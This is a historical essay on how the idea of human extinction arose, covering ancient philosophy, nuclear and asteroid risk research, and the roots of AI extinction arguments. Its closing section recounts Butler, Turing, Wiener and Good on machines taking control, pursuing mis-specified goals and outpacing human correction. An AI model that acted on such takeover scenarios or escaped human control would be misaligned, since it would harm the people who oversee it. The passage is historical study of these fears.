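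The anthropologist Christos Lynteris argues in *Human Extinction and the Pandemic Imaginary* that tabloids, epidemiologists and scholars all treat human extinction as "apocalyptic", which hides how recent the idea is.

### Why nobody thought of it earlier

Moynihan thinks belief in gods was part of the reason, but some ancient writers had very little religion and still did not arrive at the idea of human extinction. The Roman poet Lucretius thought that the soul dies with the body, that the gods take no interest in us and that our world will one day fall apart. He also wrote that nothing in nature is the only one of its kind, and that other worlds must have peoples and wild animals.

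Moynihan blames a deeper assumption, which historians of ideas call the principle of plenitude. In its simplest form, the principle is that whatever can happen will happen. A stronger version adds that it will happen again and again, and the strongest is that all of it is happening now and always will be. Most people today would call an event possible if it involves no contradiction, even if it never occurs. Ancient philosophers, he argues, tended to call a thing possible if it sometimes happens. On that definition, humans are possible because they exist now, so in endless time they will exist again, however long the gap. In his reconstruction, Aristotle also applied this reasoning to the past. Because the world has always existed, any species that could vanish for good would already have vanished, yet the world is full of species.

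This definition of possibility doesn't quite guarantee that humanity would return. Something that happens only once still happens at some time, so humanity would count as possible even if it existed for one period and never returned. Guaranteeing a return requires either the stronger version of the principle or an endless universe that keeps rearranging the same matter.

Medieval Christians fitted God into this scheme by reasoning that a perfect creator makes the world as good as it can be, so a loss in one place must bring a gain in another. In the 1730s, Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man* still treated even the destruction of the Earth as serving a good end, and compared us to a lamb that licks the butcher's hand. By then astronomers knew that stars and planets perish, but hardly anyone minded, because people assumed that other planets were inhabited too and that new planets would replace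 any that died. Moynihan calls this attitude "cosmic nonchalance".

Theologians took the first steps toward the idea of permanent human extinction. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali, around 1100, and later Christians such as William of Ockham thought that if everything had to be as it is, as Aristotle held, God would not have been free to make a different world. To defend that freedom, they discussed things that God could have done but never did. Some even considered a world without human minds, though they were sure God would never create it. So although Moynihan calls permanent extinction "unthinkable" in Plato's day, that word is too strong for the fourteenth century.

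### Fossils, populations and comets

The reasons for thinking humans could go extinct came from the sciences. In the 1680s Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley suggested that great upheavals of the Earth had killed off prehistoric creatures, but few people believed them. From the 1740s naturalists puzzled over reports of enormous bones in Siberia and America. In the 1750s the geologist Georges Buffon accepted that species had died out, and wondered which animals would take our place after us. By the 1790s most naturalists agreed that species had died out.

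The study of populations let writers think of the number of humans as something that could fall to zero. In 1721 Montesquieu imagined our species dying out through infertility. Mathematicians also found ways to reason about the probability of events that had never happened, and in 1773 Joseph Lalande used these methods to calculate how likely a comet was to hit the Earth.

Fossils alone did not settle whether humans could go extinct. To believe in human extinction, a person had to accept both that species die out and that nature does not replace them. Charles Lyell, the geologist who inspired Darwin, believed so firmly in a balanced Earth that he expected iguanodons to reappear once conditions suited them. Pierre-Simon Laplace warned that the small chance of a comet strike adds up over long periods, but was confident that civilisation would start again afterwards. Baron d'Holbach, an outspoken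 atheist, accepted both ideas in the 1770s, and wrote that if the Earth perished our species would disappear with it for ever.

Novelists took up the subject soon afterwards. The earliest such fiction on Moynihan's timeline, *Le Dernier Homme* ("The Last Man", 1805) by the former priest Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, draws on scripture. God sends Adam back to Earth to persuade the last man who can father children to give up his wife so that the world can end. The dead then rise from their graves.

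Moynihan considers Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) the first proper depiction of a human extinction that is not also the end of the world. A plague kills all but a handful of people, and typhus and a shipwreck then kill the narrator's last companions, while the seasons and animal life continue as before. A self-appointed prophet in Paris promises his followers that they will be safe from the plague, but they catch it too. Shelley still gave the story a religious frame by pretending to have pieced it together from leaves on which the Sibyl, the ancient prophetess of Cumae, had written her predictions.

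### Greek floods and Christian souls

The philosopher Émile Torres begins the history much earlier, following the idea in *Human Extinction* (2024) from the first Greek philosophers to current work on existential risk. Torres's Salon article *We're all gonna die!* (2023) is a shorter version. Xenophanes, born around 570 BCE, knew that people had found the remains of sea creatures on Malta and Paros. He concluded that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases, and that each wet phase drowns all humans. He thought this had happened infinitely many times and would happen infinitely many more, with people always coming back. Empedocles held a similar view, as did many Stoics, who expected fire to consume the world and the same world to begin again.

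Torres calls this extinction in the weak sense, meaning that humanity disappears but later returns. In the strong sense, humanity disappears permanently, which is what most people now mean by "extinction."

Torres argues that Christianity made even weak extinction almost inconceivable for about fifteen hundred years. Asking whether humanity could go extinct would have been like asking whether circles can have corners. Christians believed that every human being is immortal, so humanity could not cease to exist. They also believed that people were central to God's plan, and that history could not end with everybody gone because God could then never reward the righteous or punish the wicked.

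In 4 Ezra, every living person dies and the world falls silent for a week, but the souls of the dead wait in chambers until God raises them. Torres could therefore answer that the book is not a counter-example, because the dead have not ceased to exist.

Torres thinks two nineteenth-century developments revived the idea of human extinction, this time in its strong form. Educated Europeans began to lose their faith, which made permanent extinction conceivable. Then, in the 1850s, physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics, under which usable energy always runs down, and concluded that the Sun would burn out and the Earth would freeze. Torres distinguishes what is possible in principle from what people should expect. Earlier writers had imagined plenty of disasters (in one Edgar Allan Poe story, a passing comet strips the nitrogen from the air and the world burns), but they had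 little or no evidence for them. The second law gave physicists evidence that extinction was certain in the long run, though they put it tens of millions of years away.

### Where the two histories disagree

Moynihan and Torres agree about what the Greeks believed but disagree about whether expecting humanity to vanish and return counts as thinking about extinction. If extinction means a permanent end, Moynihan is right that it doesn't count. Torres's label is still useful, because many Greeks, unlike most Christians, could picture a time when no human being existed anywhere.

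Torres and Moynihan disagree more substantially about what kept people from the idea of human extinction. Torres emphasises Christian doctrine, while Moynihan emphasises plenitude. Lucretius is evidence for Moynihan's view, because he believed in neither immortal souls nor a divine plan and still expected nature to replace whatever it lost. D'Holbach and the Marquis de Sade, whom Moynihan names as the first advocate of voluntary human extinction, are evidence for Torres's view, because both were among the fiercest atheists of their day. Both obstacles were probably real. D'Holbach and Shelley wrote well before the 1850s, so Torres's date fits better as the time when scientists in general began to take extinction seriously than as the time when somebody first had the idea.

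Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, gives Darwin the leading role in the history of the idea of human extinction in the English-speaking world. Darwin made extinction an ordinary and gradual part of evolution, which people could therefore foresee and plan against. Moynihan thinks Darwin's early readers were too sure of progress to worry much about dying out, and feared degeneration instead. Harper points out that this fear fed eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and complains that the word never appears in Moynihan's book. In a 1936 eugenics lecture, the biologist Julian Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself without eugenic measures.

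Harper also notes that Moynihan worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied extinction risks, and that Moynihan tells the story as a triumph of reason. This is a fair warning about Moynihan's tone. But Torres agrees with Moynihan that permanent extinction is a modern idea, despite having attacked the institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, in terms Harper himself calls hyperbolic. And a link to eugenics, though embarrassing, is not evidence that the idea comes from the Book of Revelation.

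### An obstacle to the idea

If Moynihan and Torres are right, it is hard to defend the claim that fears of AI extinction descend from Western apocalyptic religion. In the AI extinction narrative, nobody survives and nothing ever remedies the loss. People are unlikely to have taken that idea from Christian teaching, because Christian teachers thought it impossible and some of the first Europeans to accept it had given up that teaching.

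A defender of the descent claim can answer that extinction is what remains of the apocalypse without God. Torres's opening chapter is titled "An Apocalypse Without Kingdom". The defender can also point out that Christians had replaced the Greek cycles with a history that runs once, from creation to judgement. Someone who believes in cycles can stop believing in gods and still expect humanity to return, but someone who believes that history runs only once has no such expectation left after losing faith in God's promise.

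This is a better argument than pointing to resemblances, and part of it may be true. But belief in plenitude, the idea that nature will fill every gap on this planet or another, outlived the Greek cycles. Christians and deists held it, and some scientists still did in the nineteenth century. To give it up, they had to lose faith in God's promise and also see evidence that species die out for good and that much of the universe is empty.

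Christianity does not have to permanently prevent people from believing that humans could go extinct. Riedener's *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, which follows the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, treats extinction as a real possibility that depends partly on us. The host of the 80,000 Hours interview knows religious people who reason that since God leaves it to us to end poverty, he might also leave our survival to us.

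### Imagery, urgency and moral tone

The concept of human extinction can be new even if the images and feelings around it are old. Moynihan came to accept something like this. In his 2024 essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he keeps his distinction but concedes that "vestiges" of older apocalypses may distort how people think about modern catastrophes. He suspects that he overreached in this way at the end of his own book.

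Some of Moynihan's examples concern superintelligence. Late medieval theologians imagined a God with unlimited power who was not bound by human ideas of goodness. They distinguished what God has chosen to do from everything he could do, and Moynihan compares this with the difference between an aligned AI and an unaligned one. He also compares the hope that an aligned AI will settle every question with the Christian hope for a thousand years of peace. But he does not trace a line of influence from theologians such as Ockham to the people who write about AI. He also finds a link between perfection and extinction in the Sanskrit *nirvāṇa* and the Arabic *fanāʾ*, so this part of the inheritance would not be uniquely Christian.

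Discussions of human extinction do borrow religious imagery, but this proves little about where the idea came from. The 1998 asteroid film *Armageddon* is named after the battlefield in Revelation, yet astronomers' knowledge of asteroids doesn't come from the Bible.

The encyclopedia article *End of the World, Religious and Philosophical Aspects of* describes attempts to date the end of the world in all cultures, but nowhere more intensely than in Western Europe. Moynihan describes a chronicle from the 1400s with four blank pages for readers to fill in the rest of history. Most early writers on extinction did not think the end was close, which suggests they had not simply taken over this habit. Laplace considered a comet strike unlikely, and the death of the Sun was expected to be millions of years off. The public may have been different, since rumours about Lalande's comet paper set off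 a panic in Paris in 1773, which Voltaire mocked. Both historians date serious alarm about extinction to the hydrogen bomb, which gave people a reason to think the end might be near that did not depend on religion.

The moral tone of extinction fears is the part most likely to have been inherited from religion. Bertrand Russell, a convinced atheist, wrote about the death of the solar system as though it made everything people had done pointless. Moynihan, following Blumenberg, thinks Russell could feel so cheated only because part of him still expected the eternal life that Christianity had promised. This explanation is plausible for a catastrophe millions of years away, but less convincing for one that might kill the reader's children, because people can dread that without any theology.

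The reply supports only a weaker version of the claim that fears of AI extinction descend from apocalyptic religion. Christian habits of thought may help explain why some people expect history to have a climax, and why an AI that perfects the world seems the natural alternative to one that kills everyone. They do not explain how people came to believe that everyone could die and stay dead.

### Outside Europe

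Both histories are mainly about the West. Torres says so, and Moynihan admitted that his book probably contains a lot of Eurocentrism, partly because he could find few good English-language histories of ideas elsewhere. He had since looked into the Mohists, ancient Chinese philosophers who taught impartial concern for everyone. His impression "at a cursory glance" was that in their thought heaven, *tian*, still ensures that good wins in the end. That is little evidence, and his general statements about ancient mythologies are only a hypothesis for China and India.

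A fuller history might include Chinese thinkers such as Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century philosopher whose interpretation of Confucius became the orthodox one. He noticed shells in mountain rocks and concluded, much as Xenophanes had, that the rocks had once been under water. He also told his students that when people have lost the Way completely, heaven and earth will churn back into chaos, people and things will all perish, and everything will begin again. This is extinction in Torres's weak sense, caused by human wickedness.

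People who believe in recurring worlds, as many Hindus do, have the same reason as the Greeks not to expect permanent extinction. But if Christians had no idea of permanent extinction either, its absence from Asian traditions cannot explain why Westerners fear it more. Europeans learned from fossils and physics that a species can vanish for good, and people in Beijing or Delhi could have learned this from the same evidence, whatever their scriptures taught.

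## How nuclear and asteroid research made extinction a calculated risk

By 1900 scientists knew that species die out and that the Sun would not last for ever, but nobody could say how likely humanity was to disappear in a given century. Researchers began to answer that question in the 1940s, first for nuclear weapons and later for asteroids. Their papers can help trace the source of modern fears of extinction, because the researchers set out their reasoning, including what alarmed and reassured them.

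### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, which splits heavy nuclei such as uranium. Stars release it by fusion, which joins light nuclei and needs enormous heat. During the Second World War Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, realised that an atomic explosion might supply that heat. If nitrogen nuclei in the air began to fuse, the energy might ignite the air next to them, and the fire could spread round the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, took this danger to his colleague Arthur Compton. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would rather accept Nazi rule than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Philip Ball, the critic of AI warnings, tells the story in *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023).

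In a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which physicists usually call LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller assessed whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Five bombs had already gone off without doing so, but Teller wanted to build a far more powerful one that ran on fusion.

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air produces more energy than it loses, so the three physicists compared gains and losses at every temperature. They looked mainly at the energy gained from nitrogen, because the nuclei of the other gases in air are much more stable. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide, so they assumed the worst case, in which any two nuclei that met with enough energy would fuse and each fusion would release as much energy as the most powerful of the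 common reactions. Later measurements suggest that the true fusion rate is at most half what they assumed.

Electrons cause the losses. In air that hot, they break loose from their atoms, take energy from the nuclei, and radiate it when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the patch hot.

Losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but shrank as the air got hotter, falling to 1.6 at about a hundred billion degrees, which they admitted was "disquieting".

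No bomb the physicists could foresee would have heated enough air to that temperature. Fusing nitrogen throws out fast helium nuclei, which travel about 57 metres through air, so a ball of hot air smaller than that would leak its energy into the cold air around it. Heating a ball 57 metres in radius to a hundred billion degrees would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. If a fire did start, it would soon grow so large that radiation would hit electrons on its way out and take still more energy from them. The physicists expected this loss to put the fire out within a few hundred metres.

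They were not quite certain, and wrote that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and few experiments supported it. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, had no such doubts. In a March 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later reposted, Bethe (2020) argued that the air around a bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so fusion there must be rarer than in stars, where it is already slow. He later said that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

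Despite what Bethe said, people usually attach a probability to the story. Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found nothing in LA-602 that anyone could have used to calculate that figure. Bethe told him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". But Compton never corrected Buck, and Kent infers that he did consider three in a million roughly the highest acceptable risk. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so that risk equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

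Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, used this kind of multiplication to criticise physicists who had defended a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the collider might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists put the chance below two in a hundred million over ten years and called the experiment safe. Kent replied that, with six billion people alive, this limit still allowed an average toll of up to 120 deaths. Another group had said that a limit of about one in ten thousand left a comfortable margin, but removed the remark after he criticised it. Kent calculated that a collider would need a risk below about one in a million billion per year to match existing rules on radiation, even if future generations were ignored.

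An argument can support a very small risk estimate only if the argument itself is almost certainly right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and the risk in those cases is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

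### Ash on a fishing boat

Eight years after LA-602, American bomb designers did make a serious mistake. On 1 March 1954 they exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They had assumed that the more common form of lithium in its fuel would hardly react. It did react, and the explosion was about three times as powerful as planned.

Los Alamos scientists had already estimated in 1945 that ten to a hundred of Teller's proposed bombs might endanger the whole world with radioactivity, according to Business Insider's *Here's How Many 'Super Nukes' American Scientists Thought It Would Take*. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, made a similar estimate for ordinary atomic bombs. But American officials told soldiers and the public that radiation was the least of a bomb's effects, and that people could remove what was left with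 a broom or soap and water.

*The Bravo Test and the Death and Life of the Global Ecosystem* (2015) describes what happened to the crew of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat more than 100 kilometres from the 1954 Bravo hydrogen bomb test. About three hours after the flash, radioactive ash began to fall on them and built up in a thick layer. When they reached port two weeks later, doctors treated them all for radiation poisoning, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Reporters around the world began to write about "fallout", a word that few people outside the military had used before.

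Japanese scientists analysed the ash, and one of them, Yasushi Nishiwaki, gave measurements to Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in London. Rotblat worked out that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission in a uranium casing, which also produced an extreme amount of radioactive fallout. He discussed these findings with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was drafting a public warning. Albert Einstein signed the warning a few days before he died, and Russell presented it in London on 9 July 1955.

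*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) has eleven signatories, including Hideki Yukawa, the first Japanese winner of a Nobel Prize, and Percy Bridgman, an American physicist who had worried in 1946 that an underwater nuclear test might ignite the sea. They wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race", and that no expert considered this certain. They added that experts' opinions seemed to depend on how much they knew and not on their politics: "the men who know most are the most gloomy". This is a poor general rule, since Bethe knew more than almost anyone about whether the atmosphere could ignite and was the least gloomy. But it is a claim about evidence, which other people could check. The signatories also asked readers to think of themselves as members of a biological species that could disappear.

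The manifesto led to a series of conferences on nuclear weapons, the first in 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Canada. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* lists 22 participants by country, including seven from the United States, three from Japan and one from China.

Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru of India had called for a halt to testing within about a month of Bravo. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, he wrote that if people ever used these weapons in war, "humanity perishes", and that eminent scientists thought continued tests might endanger humanity's future even without a war. His government wanted its own study, and in April 1956 the physicists Homi Bhabha and D. S. Kothari met colleagues in Bombay to plan it. According to the minutes, in the papers of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research (1956), they agreed that the study would contain nothing new for advanced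 countries but would be useful to India and its neighbours. They also asked the editors to mark conclusions as tentative wherever the data were scanty. One member proposed new research in Travancore, on the south-west coast, where radioactive sands expose people to five to ten times the normal background radiation. Their neighbours a few miles away ate the same food and had the same habits, so scientists could compare the two groups.

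The book appeared in 1956 as the Defence Science Organisation's *Nuclear explosions and their effects*, with a foreword by Nehru. Its last chapter opens with a quotation, almost certainly from the manifesto, because Kothari wrote to Russell to apologise for a mistake over who had written it. He promised to add Max Born and Linus Pauling to the list of signatories in the next printing, according to the summary of his letter in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 116966*. In November 1956 a speaker in the Indian parliament warned that rivalry between scientists might bring about "a complete extinction of the human race".

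The physicist K. S. Krishnan reviewed the second edition for All India Radio in a script archived as *Book review* (Krishnan, 1959). He thought it fitting that the book came from a country with no nuclear weapons, because states that had them tended to overstate or understate the danger. He was most concerned about genetic damage, which he believed even the smallest dose of radiation could cause. He said that how much of that risk to accept was an ethical problem.

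Bhabha and Kothari had studied at Cambridge, and Nehru had been to school and university in England, so their concern doesn't prove that Indians would have arrived at the idea of extinction on their own. But the study's evidence was about blast, fallout and heredity, and Indian scientists could judge it without sharing anybody's religion. Some of the most important evidence had come from Japan.

### Dust, smoke and people not yet born

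Luis Alvarez, a physicist who had watched the bombing of Hiroshima from an observation plane, helped explain the death of the dinosaurs. In 1980 he, his son Walter and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported that a thin layer of clay in Italy, formed when the dinosaurs disappeared, contained about thirty times as much iridium as the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites. They concluded that an asteroid about ten kilometres across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to darken the sky, so that plants stopped growing and animals starved. Geologists later identified the crater under the coast of Mexico.

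Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might block the Sun, as the asteroid's dust had. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published calculations of the effects in a paper nicknamed TTAPS, after their initials. Several of them had studied dust storms on Mars or the dust from asteroid impacts. In their model, soot from a war of several thousand megatons reduced daylight to a few per cent of normal, and inland temperatures fell to between minus 15 and minus 25 degrees Celsius. Turco called this "nuclear winter". In a companion paper, biologists led by Paul Ehrlich wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

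Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*, asked in *Foreign Affairs* that winter how much worse extinction would be than a war with survivors. He supposed that the population stayed at about five billion, people lived for about a hundred years and humanity lasted for ten million years, which is typical of a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive generations of five billion, or 500 trillion people still to come. Extinction would then be a million times worse than a war that killed 500 million. By the same count, Compton's three in a million would mean an average loss of 1.5 billion future lives instead of 7,000 present ones.

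One can object that people who are never born lose nothing, and Sagan's total depends on his guess about how long humanity would last. But his argument gives a reason to treat extinction as a different kind of disaster from one that some people survive, without relying on divine judgement or an afterlife.

Scientists then revised the climate forecast. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that allowed for the warmth of the oceans and found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. They thought the chance that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" were right was now vanishingly low. From 2007 Alan Robock and others revived the theory with newer models, in which sunlight heats the soot and lifts it so high that it stays up for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion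 people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. At Los Alamos, Jon Reisner and colleagues had simulated a burning city in 2018 and found that much less soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. Robock's group replied that the simulation had included too little fuel.

Scientists have not settled this disagreement. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found large uncertainties at every stage, from how much would burn to how farming would cope. A Pennsylvania State University study that year estimated that the world's maize harvest would fall by about 7 per cent after a regional nuclear war and about 80 per cent after the largest one. The United Nations has appointed 21 scientists to examine the effects of nuclear war, and their report is due in 2027. Even in the worst of these forecasts some people survive, particularly in Australia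 and New Zealand, so most of the researchers now warn of mass starvation rather than extinction.

### The odds of dying by asteroid

Clark Chapman and David Morrison, two American planetary scientists, estimated the danger from asteroids and comets in *Nature* in 1994. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. An object roughly two kilometres across, big enough to ruin harvests all over the world, hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years.
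2. Suppose such an impact kills a quarter of humanity. In any one year, a person's chance of dying from one is then 1 in 500,000 times one quarter, or 1 in 2 million.
3. Over a lifetime of 65 years, that comes to about 1 in 31,000.
4. Bigger impacts would kill more people. If the average toll is 40 per cent and not 25, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 19,000.

Chapman and Morrison estimated an American's lifetime risk of dying in an asteroid or comet impact at 1 in 20,000, about the same as the risk of dying in a plane crash. Planes crash every year and no asteroid is known to have killed a large number of people, but the average risks are similar because a large enough impact would kill more than a billion people at once. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how big an object would have to be to destroy harvests worldwide.

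Most of the lifetime risk comes from catastrophes that other people would survive. An object as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, which makes the risk about one in a million per century. Since 1994 astronomers have found more than 95 per cent of nearby asteroids over a kilometre wide, and none of them will hit the Earth in the next hundred years, so the same calculation would give a much lower risk today.

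In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found a smaller asteroid, about sixty metres across, named 2024 YR4. It could destroy a city but not humanity. Early observations showed a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January 2025 the chance had passed 1 per cent, and the asteroid reached 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and which astronomers use to explain to the public how serious a possible impact is. On 18 February NASA put the chance at 3.1 per cent, the highest ever for an object of that size or larger. Within a week the chance had fallen close to zero. For the rest of 2025 there was a chance of about 4 per cent that the asteroid would hit the Moon.

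The rise came from better measurements and was not a false alarm. A few weeks of observations had narrowed the asteroid's position on that day only to a long line of places where it might be, and the Earth covered a small part of that line. As new observations shortened the line, the Earth covered a larger share of it, so the probability went up. Once the line no longer reached the Earth, the probability collapsed. Most asteroids that cause such an alert should follow this pattern, and astronomers had said from the start that the number would probably fall.

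### Leslie and Bostrom add up the risks

In *The End of the World* (1996), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie discussed many threats to human survival, including nuclear war, asteroids, disease, particle physics experiments and intelligent machines. He thought humanity had perhaps a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries.

Leslie also defended the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter had devised. Suppose an urn contains either ten names or a thousand, and you are 98 per cent sure that it is a thousand. Your name is among the first three drawn. The chance of that was 30 per cent with ten names and 0.3 per cent with a thousand, so you should now think ten about twice as likely as a thousand. Leslie argued that we should reason the same way about our place in history. If humanity lasts for millions of years, we are surprisingly early, so we should raise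 our estimate of the chance that it will end soon. Many philosophers reject this, mainly because nobody drew us at random from everyone who will ever live. Despite its name, the argument is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in light of evidence.

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Like Leslie, whose work he drew on, he wrote about nuclear war, nuclear winter, asteroids and badly designed superintelligence. He counted the first atomic test as the first existential risk that people had created. He knew that the test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but he argued that a risk depends on what people know at the time. In 1945 some physicists were still unsure, although Bethe had been sure from the start that it was impossible.

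Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the total chance of an existential catastrophe below 25 per cent. Like Leslie's figure, this is a personal judgement, whereas Chapman and Morrison calculated theirs. Astronomers can count asteroids and craters, but there are no past human extinctions or wars between superpowers with hydrogen bombs to count. If religious habits of thought have influenced estimates of extinction risk, they had the most room to do so in totals like Bostrom's and Leslie's, which combine many uncertain dangers into a single number. But neither Bostrom nor Leslie appealed to scripture, and a reader can reject their totals and still accept the work on individual dangers.

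### Clocks and paradise

*The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (Moynihan, 2019) presents the study of existential risk as a continuation of the Enlightenment, and the research on bombs and asteroids supports this view. Researchers worked from nuclear physics, fallout, iridium and orbits, and revised their conclusions when the evidence changed. Bethe quickly dismissed the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, Thompson and Schneider lowered estimates of how severe nuclear winter would be, and astronomers have ruled out most of the large impacts that Chapman and Morrison feared.

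Public discussion of these risks often used older, religious language. The manifesto offers readers a choice between "a new Paradise" and "universal death", although Russell was an atheist. Oppenheimer quoted a Hindu scripture, the Bhagavad Gita, when recalling the first test. Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, nearly two months before the scientific paper came out. In an article for The Conversation, a scholar of ancient apocalypses and a scholar of the press counted 9,380 articles in three American newspapers from 1980 to 2023 that used "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" about nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war was the most common of these subjects until the end of the Cold War, and AI overtook it in 2023.

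A phrase like "universal death" is more memorable than a safety factor of 1.6, and people who grew up hearing sermons about judgement may have responded to it more strongly. Showing this would require evidence of how audiences reacted.

The best-known image is the Doomsday Clock. Former Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. She chose the time because it looked good on the page. The *Bulletin*'s experts now set the clock each year by discussion, not by formula, and in January 2026 they put it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The clock's name and midnight deadline come from the language of the Last Judgement, and critics fairly complain that it presents the experts' opinion as if it were a measurement. But the experts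 have moved the hands back eight times. The largest such move was in 1991, to seventeen minutes, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range weapons.

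## Where the argument that AI could end humanity came from

The scientists who set the Doomsday Clock warn about bombs that already exist, but nobody has built the machine that Coxon and Hubinger fear, so warnings about it depend on an argument about how it would behave. Writers have been developing that argument since 1863, and most of them named the people whose ideas they used, which makes its origins easier to trace than any influence from the Book of Revelation.

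### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who farmed sheep nearby and had been reading Darwin. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. Butler argued that people keep the designs that serve them and drop the rest, so human choice does for machines what natural selection does for animals. His example of a vestigial organ was the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad base that kept the heat off the table.

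Butler concluded that humans would become the inferior race because machines were developing much faster than animals and people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. He expected people to survive, living with machines as horses and dogs live with us. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need humans to build, feed and repair them. He saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own. He called for "war to the death" against every machine, and said that if people found this impossible, they were already slaves.

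Butler was a clergyman's son who had given up plans to be ordained, and his machines, free of "sin, shame, and sorrow", sound like saints in heaven. The letter is partly a joke, and the religious language may be part of the joke. The letter's reasoning comes from Darwin. The American botanist Asa Gray had already compared the improvement of boats to natural selection in 1860, perhaps the first such comparison in print, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*.

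Butler reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, cited in a 1951 lecture. Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as Butler had described, but he did not say what they would do with it. He expected fierce opposition to building them, and mentioned Galileo's troubles with the Church.

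Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), also started from Butler. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people can always correct a machine because they made it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but he argued that machines work so much faster than people that the understanding may come too late, as when a driver brakes after the car has hit the wall.

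Speed matters most when the instructions are wrong. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener worried more about machines that would learn to fight a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach them would probably have wiped out humanity already. If the rules for winning left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

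His literary examples were stories about magic that carries out requests too literally. A sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on an Indian talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The world does not end in any of these stories. If the worry about machines with the wrong goals came from an older kind of story, it was probably the story of the careless wish, which also appears in the Greek myth of Midas.

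The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and they would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

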